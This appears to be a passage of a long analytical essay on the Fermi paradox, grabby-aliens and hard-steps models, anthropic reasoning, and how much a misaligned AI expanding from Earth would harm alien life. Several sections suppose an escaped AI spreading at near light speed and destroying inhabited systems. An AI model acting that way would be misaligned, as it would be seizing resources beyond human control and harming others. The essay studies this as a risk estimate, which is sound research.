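Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet could support it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) puts the gap at about 400 million years, with a range of 200 to 800 million. Some scientists conclude that life begins easily, since an improbable event would probably have taken much longer.

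The physicist Brandon Carter argued that life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence that life is common than it looks. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began early enough for intelligence to evolve before the planet became uninhabitable. Many of them would see an early start even if life had begun on only one planet in a trillion.

A small calculation shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose the path to humans had *n* very improbable steps and the origin of life was the first. On the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps fall like *n* random points along the habitable period. The chance that the first one falls within a fraction *x* of that period is

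1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

Hanson and colleagues take Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years, so life that began within 400 million years began in the first 7.4% of it. The chance of such an early start is 37% with six improbable steps and 21% with three. If life begins easily, the chance is at most 100%, so Earth's history favours an easy origin by less than three to one with six steps and less than five to one with three.

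### Why the galaxy could be empty

A factor of five makes little difference if the chance of life beginning on a planet is uncertain by many powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it is, and that people are surprised by an empty sky only because they ignore this uncertainty. They start from the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate the number N of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way:

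N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the share of stars with planets, and n_e the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a share f_l of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a share f_i of those with life. A share f_c of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for L years on average.

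People usually estimate N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, by putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation. The resulting estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. If N were above 100, the chance of an empty galaxy would be practically zero.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with this method using an invented example with nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so multiplying the guesses gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization at each star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range and multiplies the results, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

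Both methods give an average of 100 civilizations, but with random draws, much of that average comes from a few very crowded galaxies. A typical draw gives an expected number of only about six, and draws 20 times lower are not unusual, because a few small factors can make the whole product tiny.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the Drake equation comes from f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how life began, how much of a planet's surface had the right conditions, or how long those conditions lasted. Sandberg and colleagues think the volume of suitable material alone is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten. For the rate of the chemistry, they consider a medium-sized protein finding its working shape by random search, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do,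 but the first living things had no such history. Sandberg and colleagues use a bell curve for the logarithm of the rate, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

With that curve and ranges for the other factors, the average of N is 27 million but the median is only 0.32. They then ask how much the Fermi observation should change the result. The answer depends on what people count as having observed:

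| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at any of 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies surveyed | 66% | 54% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

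The high figures in the last row depend on assuming that every civilization would eventually spread across its galaxy, so they are evidence mainly about expanding civilizations. The rows for nearby stars are a better guide to civilizations that do not expand, and those rows barely change the starting estimate.

The starting estimate depends heavily on the width of the bell curve. The reachable universe has very roughly 10¹⁹ habitable planets, based on Ord's count of stars and a simulation cited by Vallstrom in which 0.3% of stars have a suitable planet. It would probably have no other life if the chance of life per planet were below one in 10¹⁹. The probability that the chance is that low is about 35% if the curve has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, about 3% if it has 10, and less than 0.01% if it has five. Someone who thinks chemistry already rules out the most extreme rates could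 accept the method and still expect the reachable universe to have plenty of other life.

Microbes might also be more common than these figures suggest. Sandberg and colleagues use f_l only for life that can evolve into something complex, and they note that many living things might be stuck with a simpler genetic system. Early life on Earth probably used RNA both to store information and to run its chemistry. If life elsewhere rarely gets past that stage, an AI could find many worlds with very simple organisms and almost none with animals.

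The Drake equation also counts only civilizations that exist now, so an empty galaxy today would not guarantee an empty one later.

### Expanding civilizations as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues approach expanding civilizations from a different puzzle, which is why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Their answer relies on an assumption called the hard-steps model, which Carter introduced in 1983. Evolution had to pass several steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to

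Tⁿ.

Biologists use the same mathematics for cancer. A human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell, each of which would usually take longer than a lifetime to happen. Around 40% of people still develop cancer because the body has about 30 trillion cells. Similarly, civilizations can arise in a universe with enough planets, even if almost none of those planets produce one.

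According to the formula, advanced life is much more likely to arise on long-lived planets. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years has a million (10⁶) times the chance of one that lasts five billion. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs can last for trillions of years, so if their planets are suitable, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years.

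They suggest that if expanding civilizations will soon occupy the whole universe and prevent new ones from arising, then any civilization that evolves independently must do so before that happens. It would therefore be unsurprising for such a civilization to find itself early.

Their model of expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", has three unknowns:

- **The number of hard steps.** Earth should remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. Hard steps should divide the habitable period into roughly equal parts, so the first interval suggests about four steps and the second about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and three to twelve as a plausible range.
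- **How often such civilizations begin.** They assume that humanity could soon start to expand, and that its date is typical of civilizations that do. This makes today's date a sample of when expansion begins, even if people decide to stay at home.
- **How fast they spread.** Slow ones would be visible as huge regions in the sky long before they arrived. People see none, so expansion must be fast enough to leave little time between seeing a civilization and being overtaken by it.

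Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

The model also limits how common quiet technological societies can be. Suppose some of them turn into expanding civilizations, and the rest last a million years on average. For the Milky Way to have had even one other quiet society in its history, fewer than about one in 10,000 of them could ever expand. For another to be active in the galaxy now, fewer than one in ten million could. This limit doesn't apply to microbes or animals, which could be common even if technology almost never appeared.

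### Whether evolution had any improbable steps

The calculation of how early humanity is fails if the supposed hard steps were not hard. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. Mills and colleagues accept that this makes the model attractive but offer other explanations for both facts.

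An evolutionary step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic microbe more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic microbe about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If its lineage had died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly never have known about it.

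The first lineage to succeed can also prevent later ones, either by occupying the available space or by changing the conditions that made its own origin possible. Photosynthesis, for example, added large amounts of oxygen to the air, which had almost none when life began.

Most complex cells and animals need oxygen, and Earth took billions of years to accumulate enough. Humans may therefore have arrived late because the planet was slow to become suitable. Another planet with a similar history might produce complex life on a similar schedule. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

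Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a smaller number of hard steps while accepting that the planet caused long delays. If a habitable period t_h includes delays that add up to Δ, during which the next step cannot happen, the last of *n* steps should occur on average at

t = (n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 4.56 billion years into a habitable period that Watson takes to be 5.7 billion years. Without delays, this timing fits four improbable steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three. One step is the origin of humans, and the others are probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. Watson sees no strong reason to think the origin of life was improbable, so microbes could be widespread even if animals are not.

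Estimates of how common expanding civilizations are depend heavily on the number of hard steps needed to produce a civilization. If there are six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one, compared with 1,000 times for three steps and 100 times for two. With fewer steps, humanity looks less early, and there is less need for a deadline to explain its timing. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, technological societies may be fairly common, and the absence of visible expansion becomes harder to explain, though perhaps almost none of them expand.

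### How few launches would fill the universe

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) avoids the dispute about evolution by asking how often a self-spreading process could have started without filling the universe by now. The process could be colonists or a swarm of self-replicating probes, including probes launched by an escaped AI. Kipping assumes only that the process spreads at a constant speed and that observers like us no longer arise in any galaxy it reaches.

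Let λ be the rate at which a galaxy launches such a process, n the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and u the speed of spread. A process that starts at time t′ has by time t covered a distance

D(t′) = ∫ u ds / a(s), taken from t′ to t,

where a is again the scale of space relative to today. If civilizations could first arise at time t₀, the share of galaxies that such processes have taken over by time t is

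f = 1 − exp[−λ(t − t₀) − (4π/3) n λ ∫ D(t′)³ dt′], with the integral taken from t₀ to t.

The first term in the exponent is the average number of launches within a given galaxy. The second is the average number of launches elsewhere that were near enough and early enough to have reached it. A galaxy stays free only if neither kind of launch happens. If the average number of chance events is X, the probability that none happens is e^(−X).

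| Speed of spread | Earliest launches, after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by now | Launches needed to fill 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies | about 1 in 24,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 million galaxies | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 billion galaxies | about 1 in 100 million |

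The later starting date is based on when the oldest known rocky planets formed, plus the time Earth took to produce humans. Kipping considers it very cautious, because some planets probably formed earlier and some civilizations probably evolved faster. At ten times the speed, each launch covers 1,000 times the volume, so only a thousandth as many launches are needed. The last column shows that only ten times as many launches are needed to fill the universe as to half fill it.

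Nothing has taken over this galaxy, which suggests that launches have been rarer than the half-filling rates if people live in a fairly typical place. Kipping assumes one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years), which would put about five billion galaxies in the reachable universe instead of Ord's 20 billion. A region that size would have had at most about 5,000 launches at a tenth of light speed, or about five close to light speed.

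The limit says nothing directly about how many technological societies there have been. It applies to their number per galaxy, s, multiplied by the share r that release something that spreads. For fast expansion,

s × r < one in a billion.

If each galaxy had produced 1,000 technological societies, fewer than one in a trillion of them could have released a fast-spreading AI. Soares guesses that a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he is right, and all those AIs expand at close to light speed, there can have been at most about one advanced species per 300 million galaxies. So either technological societies are extremely rare, or they hardly ever release a fast-spreading AI.

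The limit would not apply to an AI that left inhabited planets alone, because observers could still evolve inside its territory. People might not notice such an AI. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the huge energy use that astronomers look for. In that case, a sky without visible borders is only weak evidence that nothing is expanding. It would also make sense to search for small alien artefacts, such as on the Moon.

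### Reasoning from our own existence

Kipping's limit also depends on people living in a typical place, which they may not. If spreading processes had filled 99.9% of the universe, everyone able to wonder about it would live in the remaining 0.1%. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for deciding what people can learn from their own existence.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as a random draw from the actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class, so it favours hypotheses on which observers like us make up a larger share of that group.

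Suppose a fair coin toss determined what kind of universe exists. If the coin landed heads, the universe has one civilization, which resembles ours. If it landed tails, the universe has 1,000 civilizations of the same size, of which ten resemble ours and 990 live much later, around red dwarfs. You know only that you live in a civilization like ours.

| Rule | Weight for one civilization | Weight for 1,000 | Resulting chance of 1,000 |
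|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| SSA, counting everyone | 1 out of 1 | 10 out of 1,000 | 1% |
| SSA, counting only civilizations like ours | 1 out of 1 | 10 out of 10 | 50% |

The evidence is the same in every row, yet the answer ranges from almost certainly alone to almost certainly not.

Kipping finds that SSA does little to narrow down how full the universe is, if all we take into account is that we exist in a free region. SIA does much more. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, and a share e^(−kλ) of the universe remains free for them, their number is proportional to

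λ × e^(−kλ),

where k combines the speed and the time available. The number is greatest when kλ = 1, which corresponds to a universe that is 63% full. A lower rate would mean fewer civilizations, and a higher one would leave too little room for them. Kipping adds that SIA on its own would lead people to expect a crowded sky. They see a silent one, so someone who accepts SIA needs something that stops civilizations from arising, and a self-spreading process would do it.

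### Many neighbours or none

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, applies both rules to a more detailed model. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, and what share of civilizations expand. Cook then updates on three facts: humans exist 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, Earth is about four-fifths of the way through its habitable life, and humans see no expanding civilizations.

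Under SIA, there will almost certainly be many expanding civilizations within our future reach, and the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is below 0.1%. An earlier simulation by Lukas Finnveden also favoured many expanding civilizations under SIA.

In the scenario that best fits both rules, about 7,000 expanding civilizations eventually arise in a region as large as the observable universe, and they control 22% of it today. In that scenario, 2.5% of technological civilizations ever expand, which implies about 280,000 technological civilizations in all, or fewer than one per million galaxies by Ord's count. An AI could therefore have many rivals in the reachable universe and still cross hundreds of thousands of galaxies without meeting any technological society. SIA also lowers the estimated share of civilizations that expand, because each expanding civilization leaves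 less room for observers like us.

Under SSA, with all civilizations that have not yet expanded as the reference class, Cook is about 85% confident that no expanding civilization lies within our future reach. In his detailed results, however, the 85% is for the stronger claim that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The figure ranges from 64% to 92%, depending on his starting assumption about how easily life develops. SSA gives more weight to universes in which we are typical, and we are more typical if planets around red dwarfs can't support advanced life and no other civilizations appear later.

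Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA too, yet concluded that many other civilizations exist. Cook thinks they changed the reference class partway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compared humans with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. To show that humans are early, they compared them with all advanced life. Humans look early if there are many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets. But if the larger group is used throughout, humanity's arrival on a short-lived planet is evidence against that combination.

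### Why the choice is unsettled, and what would help

As Kipping says, there is no definitive theory of how to reason from one's own existence. Both rules have consequences that many people reject.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with SIA by imagining a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Few people think anyone could know so much about physics without an experiment. Defenders of SIA reply that it gives sensible answers in smaller cases and that, unlike SSA, it does not require anyone to choose a reference class.

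SSA has a similar difficulty with the future, known as the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity goes on to include trillions of trillions, being among the first 100 billion would be extremely unlikely, so under SSA people should expect humanity to end much sooner. A narrower reference class can avoid this conclusion, but there is no agreed way to choose the class, and the coin example shows how much depends on that choice.

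Cook prefers to ask how people should act instead of what they should believe. Suppose you want as much total welfare as possible, and your choice is also the choice of everyone in exactly your situation. Your decisions then matter most in universes that contain many copies of you, and these tend to contain other expanding civilizations. Cook calculates that you should act as if about 40 such civilizations were within reach. But if you care about average welfare, you should usually act as if there were none. This approach avoids choosing between SIA and SSA, but the answer depends on your ethical views.

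Observations probably can't show which rule is right, but they could bring the two rules' estimates closer together. Cook thinks it would be most useful to learn whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. If they certainly could, SSA would also imply that expanding civilizations are probably within reach. When Cook assumed only that long-lived habitable planets were very likely, the chance under SSA that we are alone fell to about 58%. SIA's estimate would hardly change either way.

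Watson recommends searching for quiet life by looking for oxygen together with methane in the atmospheres of exoplanets. The two gases destroy each other, so something must keep replacing both, and on Earth living things do. Oxygen alone would be weaker evidence, because it can also build up without life. If photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly never find the two gases together, though they may find planets with simple microbes and no oxygen. Finding both gases on several planets would support Mills and colleagues, and would mean that an AI from Earth was much more likely to reach worlds with complex life.

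A direct sighting of an expanding civilization would settle more than any of these, but one is unlikely. In the scenario that Cook finds most likely, the typical wait is 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million. Hanson and colleagues allow that astronomers may have missed such civilizations because the changes these civilizations make are subtle. If so, the borders between their territories should appear as long circular arcs across the sky, which astronomers could start looking for now.

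## How the harm changes with how common alien life is

If no alien life expanded through space, twice as many inhabited worlds would mean about twice as much harm. This doesn't hold if some civilizations do expand, because they can take space before an AI from Earth gets there. The AI would probably do the most harm if life were common enough for it to meet many societies, but not so common that expanding civilizations had already claimed nearly everything.

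### If all alien life were quiet

The observable universe has about 10²² stars. The reachable universe has about 4.5% of its volume, and an AI that kept up 80% of light speed could get to about half of that. The number of stars within its reach would be

10²² × 0.045 × 0.51 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰.

| How often life occurs | Inhabited systems in reach | Rough distance to the nearest | Rough travel time at 80% of light speed |
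|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million stars | 200 trillion | 400 light-years | 500 years |
| Once per large galaxy | 2 billion | 10 million light-years | 12 million years |
| Once per 10²⁰ stars | 2 | 10 billion light-years | 25 billion years |

A large galaxy here means one with 10¹¹ stars, the figure that Hanson and colleagues use for the Milky Way. Ord's higher estimates of the number of stars would multiply the number of inhabited systems by a factor of two to 200. The two systems in the last row are an average, so if life is that rare, there is a 14% chance (e⁻²) that the AI would never meet any.

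Alien life that stays at home would do little to slow the AI down. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, points out that such life uses an insignificant share of the universe's resources and so does not hold back anyone who expands. If the AI destroyed every inhabited system it reached, and every loss counted equally, the harm would be proportional to the number of those systems. Someone who values alien life partly for its rarity would say that the harm rises more slowly.

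The number of societies alive at any one time could be much lower than the number of planets that ever produce one. Suppose each large galaxy produces one technological society every ten billion years, and each lasts a million years, which Hanson and colleagues call generous. Only one galaxy in 10,000 would then have a living society. The AI would meet about 200,000 of them instead of two billion, though it would also prevent others from arising later. Microbial life can survive for billions of years, so much more of it would still be alive when the AI arrived.

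### Why an empty sky is weak evidence about quiet life

Searches for life have covered too few stars to distinguish between most of these possibilities. If life occurs once per million stars, the Milky Way has about 100,000 inhabited systems. Even a perfect search of 1,000 stars would still probably miss them all, since the chance of finding nothing is

e^(−1,000/1,000,000) ≈ 99.9%.

If life occurs once per large galaxy, the chance that the search finds nothing is 99.999999%. The two hypotheses differ by a factor of 100,000 in how much life they predict, but an empty search is almost equally likely under both.

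Real searches can also miss alien life that exists. Microbes don't send radio signals, and a society might send them for only a few centuries. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a survey using data from the infrared space telescope WISE found no obvious case of a galaxy where a civilization had turned most of the starlight into waste heat. That survey could not have detected microbes or a society like ours in any of the galaxies it covered.

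The Fermi observation indirectly limits how common quiet technological societies can be if some of them go on to expand. Let R be the number of technological societies for each one that expands. Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilizations arise about once per million galaxies, so an AI that took a million galaxies would cover a region that produces roughly R technological societies in its whole history. In a coauthor's Twitter poll on humanity's chances of expanding, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. If that is right, the AI would find almost no living societies. If R is 100,000, it could find many more, although most would still have died out or not yet appeared.

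Optimism about humanity's chances of settling space therefore suggests that quiet technological societies are rare, at least if humanity is typical.

### How much space rivals would leave

Lukas Finnveden's 2019 simulation estimates how much space an expansion from Earth would get if other civilizations were also expanding. It applies equally to humans and to an AI that has replaced them.

Finnveden first had to estimate f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilization able to spread between galaxies. He started with a very wide range of values. By his count, about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets were close enough, and old enough, for a civilization that arose there to have reached the Milky Way by now. If N is that number, the chance that none did is

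(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

If f were 10⁻¹⁵, the chance would be only about one in 36 million, so such civilizations are almost certainly rarer than that. He then applied the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours higher values of f because they imply more civilizations like ours. Together, the two adjustments leave a fairly narrow range for f, with a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about one planet in 26 quadrillion.

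The simulation covers a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light-years, which contains roughly 400 billion galaxies. A computer can't easily follow so many, so Finnveden used about 100,000 random points, each standing for some four million galaxies. It proceeds as follows:

1. The program starts at the Big Bang and moves forward in steps until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when very few planets are still forming.
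2. At each step, every unclaimed point has a small chance of producing an expanding civilization. The chance depends on f and on how many planets have existed long enough for one to evolve.
3. A new civilization spreads in all directions at 80% of light speed and claims every point that it reaches first.
4. The program ignores any civilization that would already have reached Earth, since none has.
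5. At the end, it compares the time when others first reached each point with the time when probes from Earth would arrive.

Finnveden ran the main version 500 times for each value of f and averaged the results according to how likely each value was. Earth's probes arrived first in only about 5% of the space they could reach. If nothing had come from Earth, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. By Ord's count, probes at this speed could reach about ten billion galaxies, so an AI from Earth would get about 500 million. About 320 million of those would otherwise have gone to other civilizations.

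At the median value of f, Earth's share is 0.5%, or about 50 million galaxies, and other civilizations would eventually have reached almost all of them. The average share is ten times higher because Earth gets a very large share in the less likely cases where civilizations are rare.

If life occurs once per large galaxy, these results reduce the number of inhabited systems the AI reaches first from two billion to an average of 100 million and a median of about ten million. If the AI has rivals, its share of space can matter as much as how common quiet life is.

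Finnveden's results change surprisingly little when he varies his assumptions about planets and evolution. The share of Earth's territory that others would otherwise have taken ranges from 49%, if planets and civilizations form early, to 81%, if they form late. The speed of travel doesn't affect the results if it is constant and the same for everyone. At twice the speed, for example, the AI and everyone else could reach eight times as much space. The absence of aliens here would then rule out civilizations in eight times as much space, which lowers the estimate of f by a factor of eight.

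Finnveden said he had little confidence in the exact values of f, but was much more willing to believe that aliens would otherwise occupy 30% to 95% of the space. Even this range depends on SIA, or on a way of making decisions that leads to the same choices. Without either, civilizations are much more likely to be very rare, and the AI might take nearly everything within reach without displacing anyone.

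In Cook's fuller model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Earth's share can shrink quickly as the number of expanding civilizations rises. In a scenario with about 150 of them in a region as large as the observable universe, a civilization from Earth gets 31% of the space that light from Earth could ever reach. In another with about 7,000, it gets around 0.1%.

### Where two domains meet

An AI's territory could be uneven in ways the averages don't show. Olson works out its shape for the simplest case, in which two civilizations expand at the same speed and each keeps whatever it reaches first.

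Take again the AI that leaves Earth just as a rival's expansion becomes visible 3 billion light-years away, with both travelling at 80% of light speed. Because the rival has already covered 2.4 billion light-years, the AI reaches a place first only if that place is more than 2.4 billion light-years closer to Earth than to the rival's home. The border therefore consists of all the points where

r₁ − r₂ = 2.4 billion light-years,

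with r₁ measured from the rival's home and r₂ from Earth. Points with a constant difference between two distances form a curved surface called a hyperboloid. Here it bends around Earth and opens away from the rival.

The AI meets the border 300 million light-years from Earth in the rival's direction. It never meets the border in the opposite direction, so it can travel the full 13.4 billion light-years possible under Olson's figures. Far from Earth, the border approaches a cone whose sides are about 37 degrees from the line pointing directly away from the rival. The cosine of that angle equals the travel speed as a fraction of light speed, so faster travel makes the cone narrower.

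By Olson's formulas, the AI ends up with about 1.3 billion galaxies, or 13% of the space it would have had without a rival. The rival would otherwise have taken 94% of those galaxies, because it could eventually have reached nearly everything the AI could. That loss is only about 7% of the rival's potential territory, which is much larger than the AI's because the rival had a head start.

Faster travel does not always give the AI more space. In this example, its territory is largest at around 75% of light speed. At 99%, the rival is only 30 million light-years away when the AI leaves, and the AI ends up with less than a tenth of what it would get at 80%. The rival's distance makes less difference than speed. Olson finds that moving the rival from just outside our supercluster of galaxies to 8 billion light-years away changes the final volume by less than a factor of about two over a wide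 range of speeds.

Galaxies lie in clusters and filaments, so probes that stop to refuel can't travel in straight lines. Olson measured the detours using 44,215 galaxies from a large computer simulation, with no jump longer than 60 million light-years. On average, the shortest route to a galaxy was only 1.1% longer than a straight line, so a smooth sphere is a good approximation of how the AI would spread.

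The 13% figure also depends on the assumptions that there are only two civilizations and that the AI sees its rival at the earliest possible moment. Rivals that had started earlier, or whose light had not yet reached Earth, would leave the AI with less.

### Neighbours that protect life or have already destroyed it

A rival's territory may contain quiet life too. If the rival protects it, that life is safe from the AI as long as the rival holds the border. If the rival has already taken apart the inhabited planets, the AI has nothing left to destroy there. The AI does less harm in both cases, but the quiet aliens are better off only in the first.

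The difference an AI makes inside its own territory also depends on how neighbouring civilizations would have treated life there. If life occurred once per large galaxy, an AI would reach 100 million inhabited systems first, on Finnveden's average. Without the AI, other civilizations would eventually have reached 64 million of these, assuming life is spread evenly. If those civilizations would have protected life, the AI is responsible for the loss of all 100 million. If they would have destroyed it, the 64 million would have been lost anyway, and the AI adds only the other 36 million to the loss.

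The AI would still have destroyed the 64 million sooner. In the example with two domains, the rival would reach places directly behind Earth at least 750 million years after the AI did. That is longer than animals are known to have existed on Earth, so a planet of microbes might have produced a whole history of complex life in the meantime. Close to the border, the AI would destroy planets only a little sooner than the rival would have.

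### A curve of harm against abundance

A simple formula can combine the number of civilizations with the space that rivals leave. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose civilizations appear at a rate x in each region of space, and a fixed share of them expand. Olson's 2014 paper, like Kipping's, treats the start of each expansion as an independent chance event, using mathematics that physicists developed for bubbles of a new phase spreading through the early universe. The unclaimed share of space is

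e^(−kx),

where k depends on how fast civilizations spread, how long they have had, and what share of them expand. The number of civilizations that the AI finds undefended in unclaimed space is then proportional to

x × e^(−kx).

This has the same form as Kipping's count of civilizations like ours, so it also peaks at kx = 1, where the slope of the curve, e^(−kx) × (1 − kx), is zero. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) uses an expression of the same form for how likely a young civilization is to appear in an untouched galaxy.

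| kx | Space still unclaimed | Undefended civilizations, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

If alien life is rare, the AI can take nearly everything within reach but finds hardly anyone there. Most of the harm to civilizations would be to those that might have arisen later. If alien life is very common, civilizations have appeared so often that rivals own almost all the space. They confine the AI to the region near Earth, where it finds few societies that nobody has already protected or destroyed. New civilizations would also stop appearing in empty galaxies, a change that *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) describes as abrupt.

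The height of the peak depends on what share of civilizations expand. The maximum of x × e^(−kx) is 1/(ek), and k is proportional to that share. If only one in a thousand civilizations expanded, rather than all of them, the AI could find up to a thousand times as many undefended civilizations. Quiet societies would therefore face the greatest danger in a universe where technological civilizations are common but few of them expand.

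Harm to microbes may not follow this curve. If life begins easily but almost never develops technology, the number of microbial worlds may depend little on x. For a fixed number m of such worlds, the AI would find m × e^(−kx) of them in unclaimed space. This number falls as expanding civilizations become more common, without first rising to a peak.

Displacement does have a peak. The AI displaces somebody from a place if no rival gets there before it and at least one would have arrived later. If ax is the average number of rivals who could arrive before the AI, and bx is the average number who could ever arrive, the chance of this is

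e^(−ax) − e^(−bx).

The AI has nobody to displace if there is no alien life, and it arrives first almost nowhere if alien life is very common. Between these extremes, it can take a lot of space that aliens would have settled. Using Finnveden's averages, it would displace them from 64% of 5%, or 3.2%, of the space within its reach.

Olson's 2020 paper also estimates where on the curve the universe might be today. If every order of magnitude for x starts out equally likely, SIA and the absence of aliens here together imply an 86% chance that kx is between 0.1 and 3, the region around the peak. At 80% of light speed, the peak corresponds to one new expanding civilization per billion years in a region of about 650 cubic billion light-years, which would contain more than 600 million galaxies by Ord's count. SSA would give much more weight to the low end.

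However, an AI leaving Earth now would take billions of years to reach most galaxies, and k grows as rivals have more time to spread. So even if today's universe is near the peak, the AI could find most of the distant places already taken, which is consistent with the small shares in Finnveden's simulation.

### If the first to arrive cannot keep its space

The border calculation, the simulation and the curve all assume that whoever reaches a place first keeps it. Olson's 2014 paper assumes that civilizations reach the limits of technology before they start to expand, so no latecomer would arrive with much better machines. If progress continued for hundreds of millions of years, a younger civilization might push the AI out of territory it had long held. The displaced civilizations could then recover some of their losses, but any quiet life the AI had destroyed would still be gone.

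The AI might also reach a region before it takes control of it. Olson's 2014 model allows for a delay between the first probes passing through a region and machines using its matter. If the delay were long, a rival could establish itself in space the AI had only crossed, and planets with life there would survive longer.

Expanders might also differ in speed. Olson's simulations suggest that fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even if they appear less often than slow ones. A slow AI could keep everything it had already taken and still be surrounded by faster rivals that started later, in which case it would do less harm than the curve indicates.

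Whether borders hold may depend on whether attack or defence is easier. Finnveden mentions Anders Sandberg's suggestion that a defender might be able to destroy its own resources before an attacker could seize them. An attacker that wanted only those resources would then have nothing to gain, but an AI that wanted to eliminate a future threat might attack anyway.

A domain could also collapse without an attack. Hanson and colleagues assume that expanding civilizations last until others displace them. If some die out on their own, less space is occupied than e^(−kx) implies, and new life could arise in the space they leave. The AI would then find more undefended life in the cases where alien life is most common.

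The rule matters most if rival civilizations let other life survive in their territory. Hanson and colleagues allow that expanding civilizations might let others arise there. A crowded universe could then have many quiet societies, nearly all of them protected by a stronger neighbour. If the AI could conquer such a neighbour, it could destroy every society in that neighbour's territory. The harm might then be greatest when alien life is common, where the curve puts it close to zero.

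## How much the harm adds to the case for preventing misalignment

People who want to protect the long-term future must divide their money and effort between preventing a misaligned AI and preventing other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. Aliens could affect that choice, because they might eventually settle the space around Earth after a pandemic but not after an AI had taken it. Lukas Finnveden used a simulation to estimate how much of that space aliens would settle, and he also wrote a formula for the value at stake.

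### Three uses of the same space

Suppose a civilization from Earth would be the first to reach a volume of space s. Let v be the value of each unit of that space if the civilization holds it. If nothing ever leaves Earth, aliens eventually settle a fraction q of the space, and the rest stays empty. Let a be the value of each unit that aliens hold, and count empty space as worth nothing. The space is then worth sv if Earth's civilization expands and sqa if it doesn't, so expansion adds

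sv − sqa = s(v − qa).

The civilization may not last long enough to expand. If p is the chance that it does, the expected gain is

sp(v − qa).

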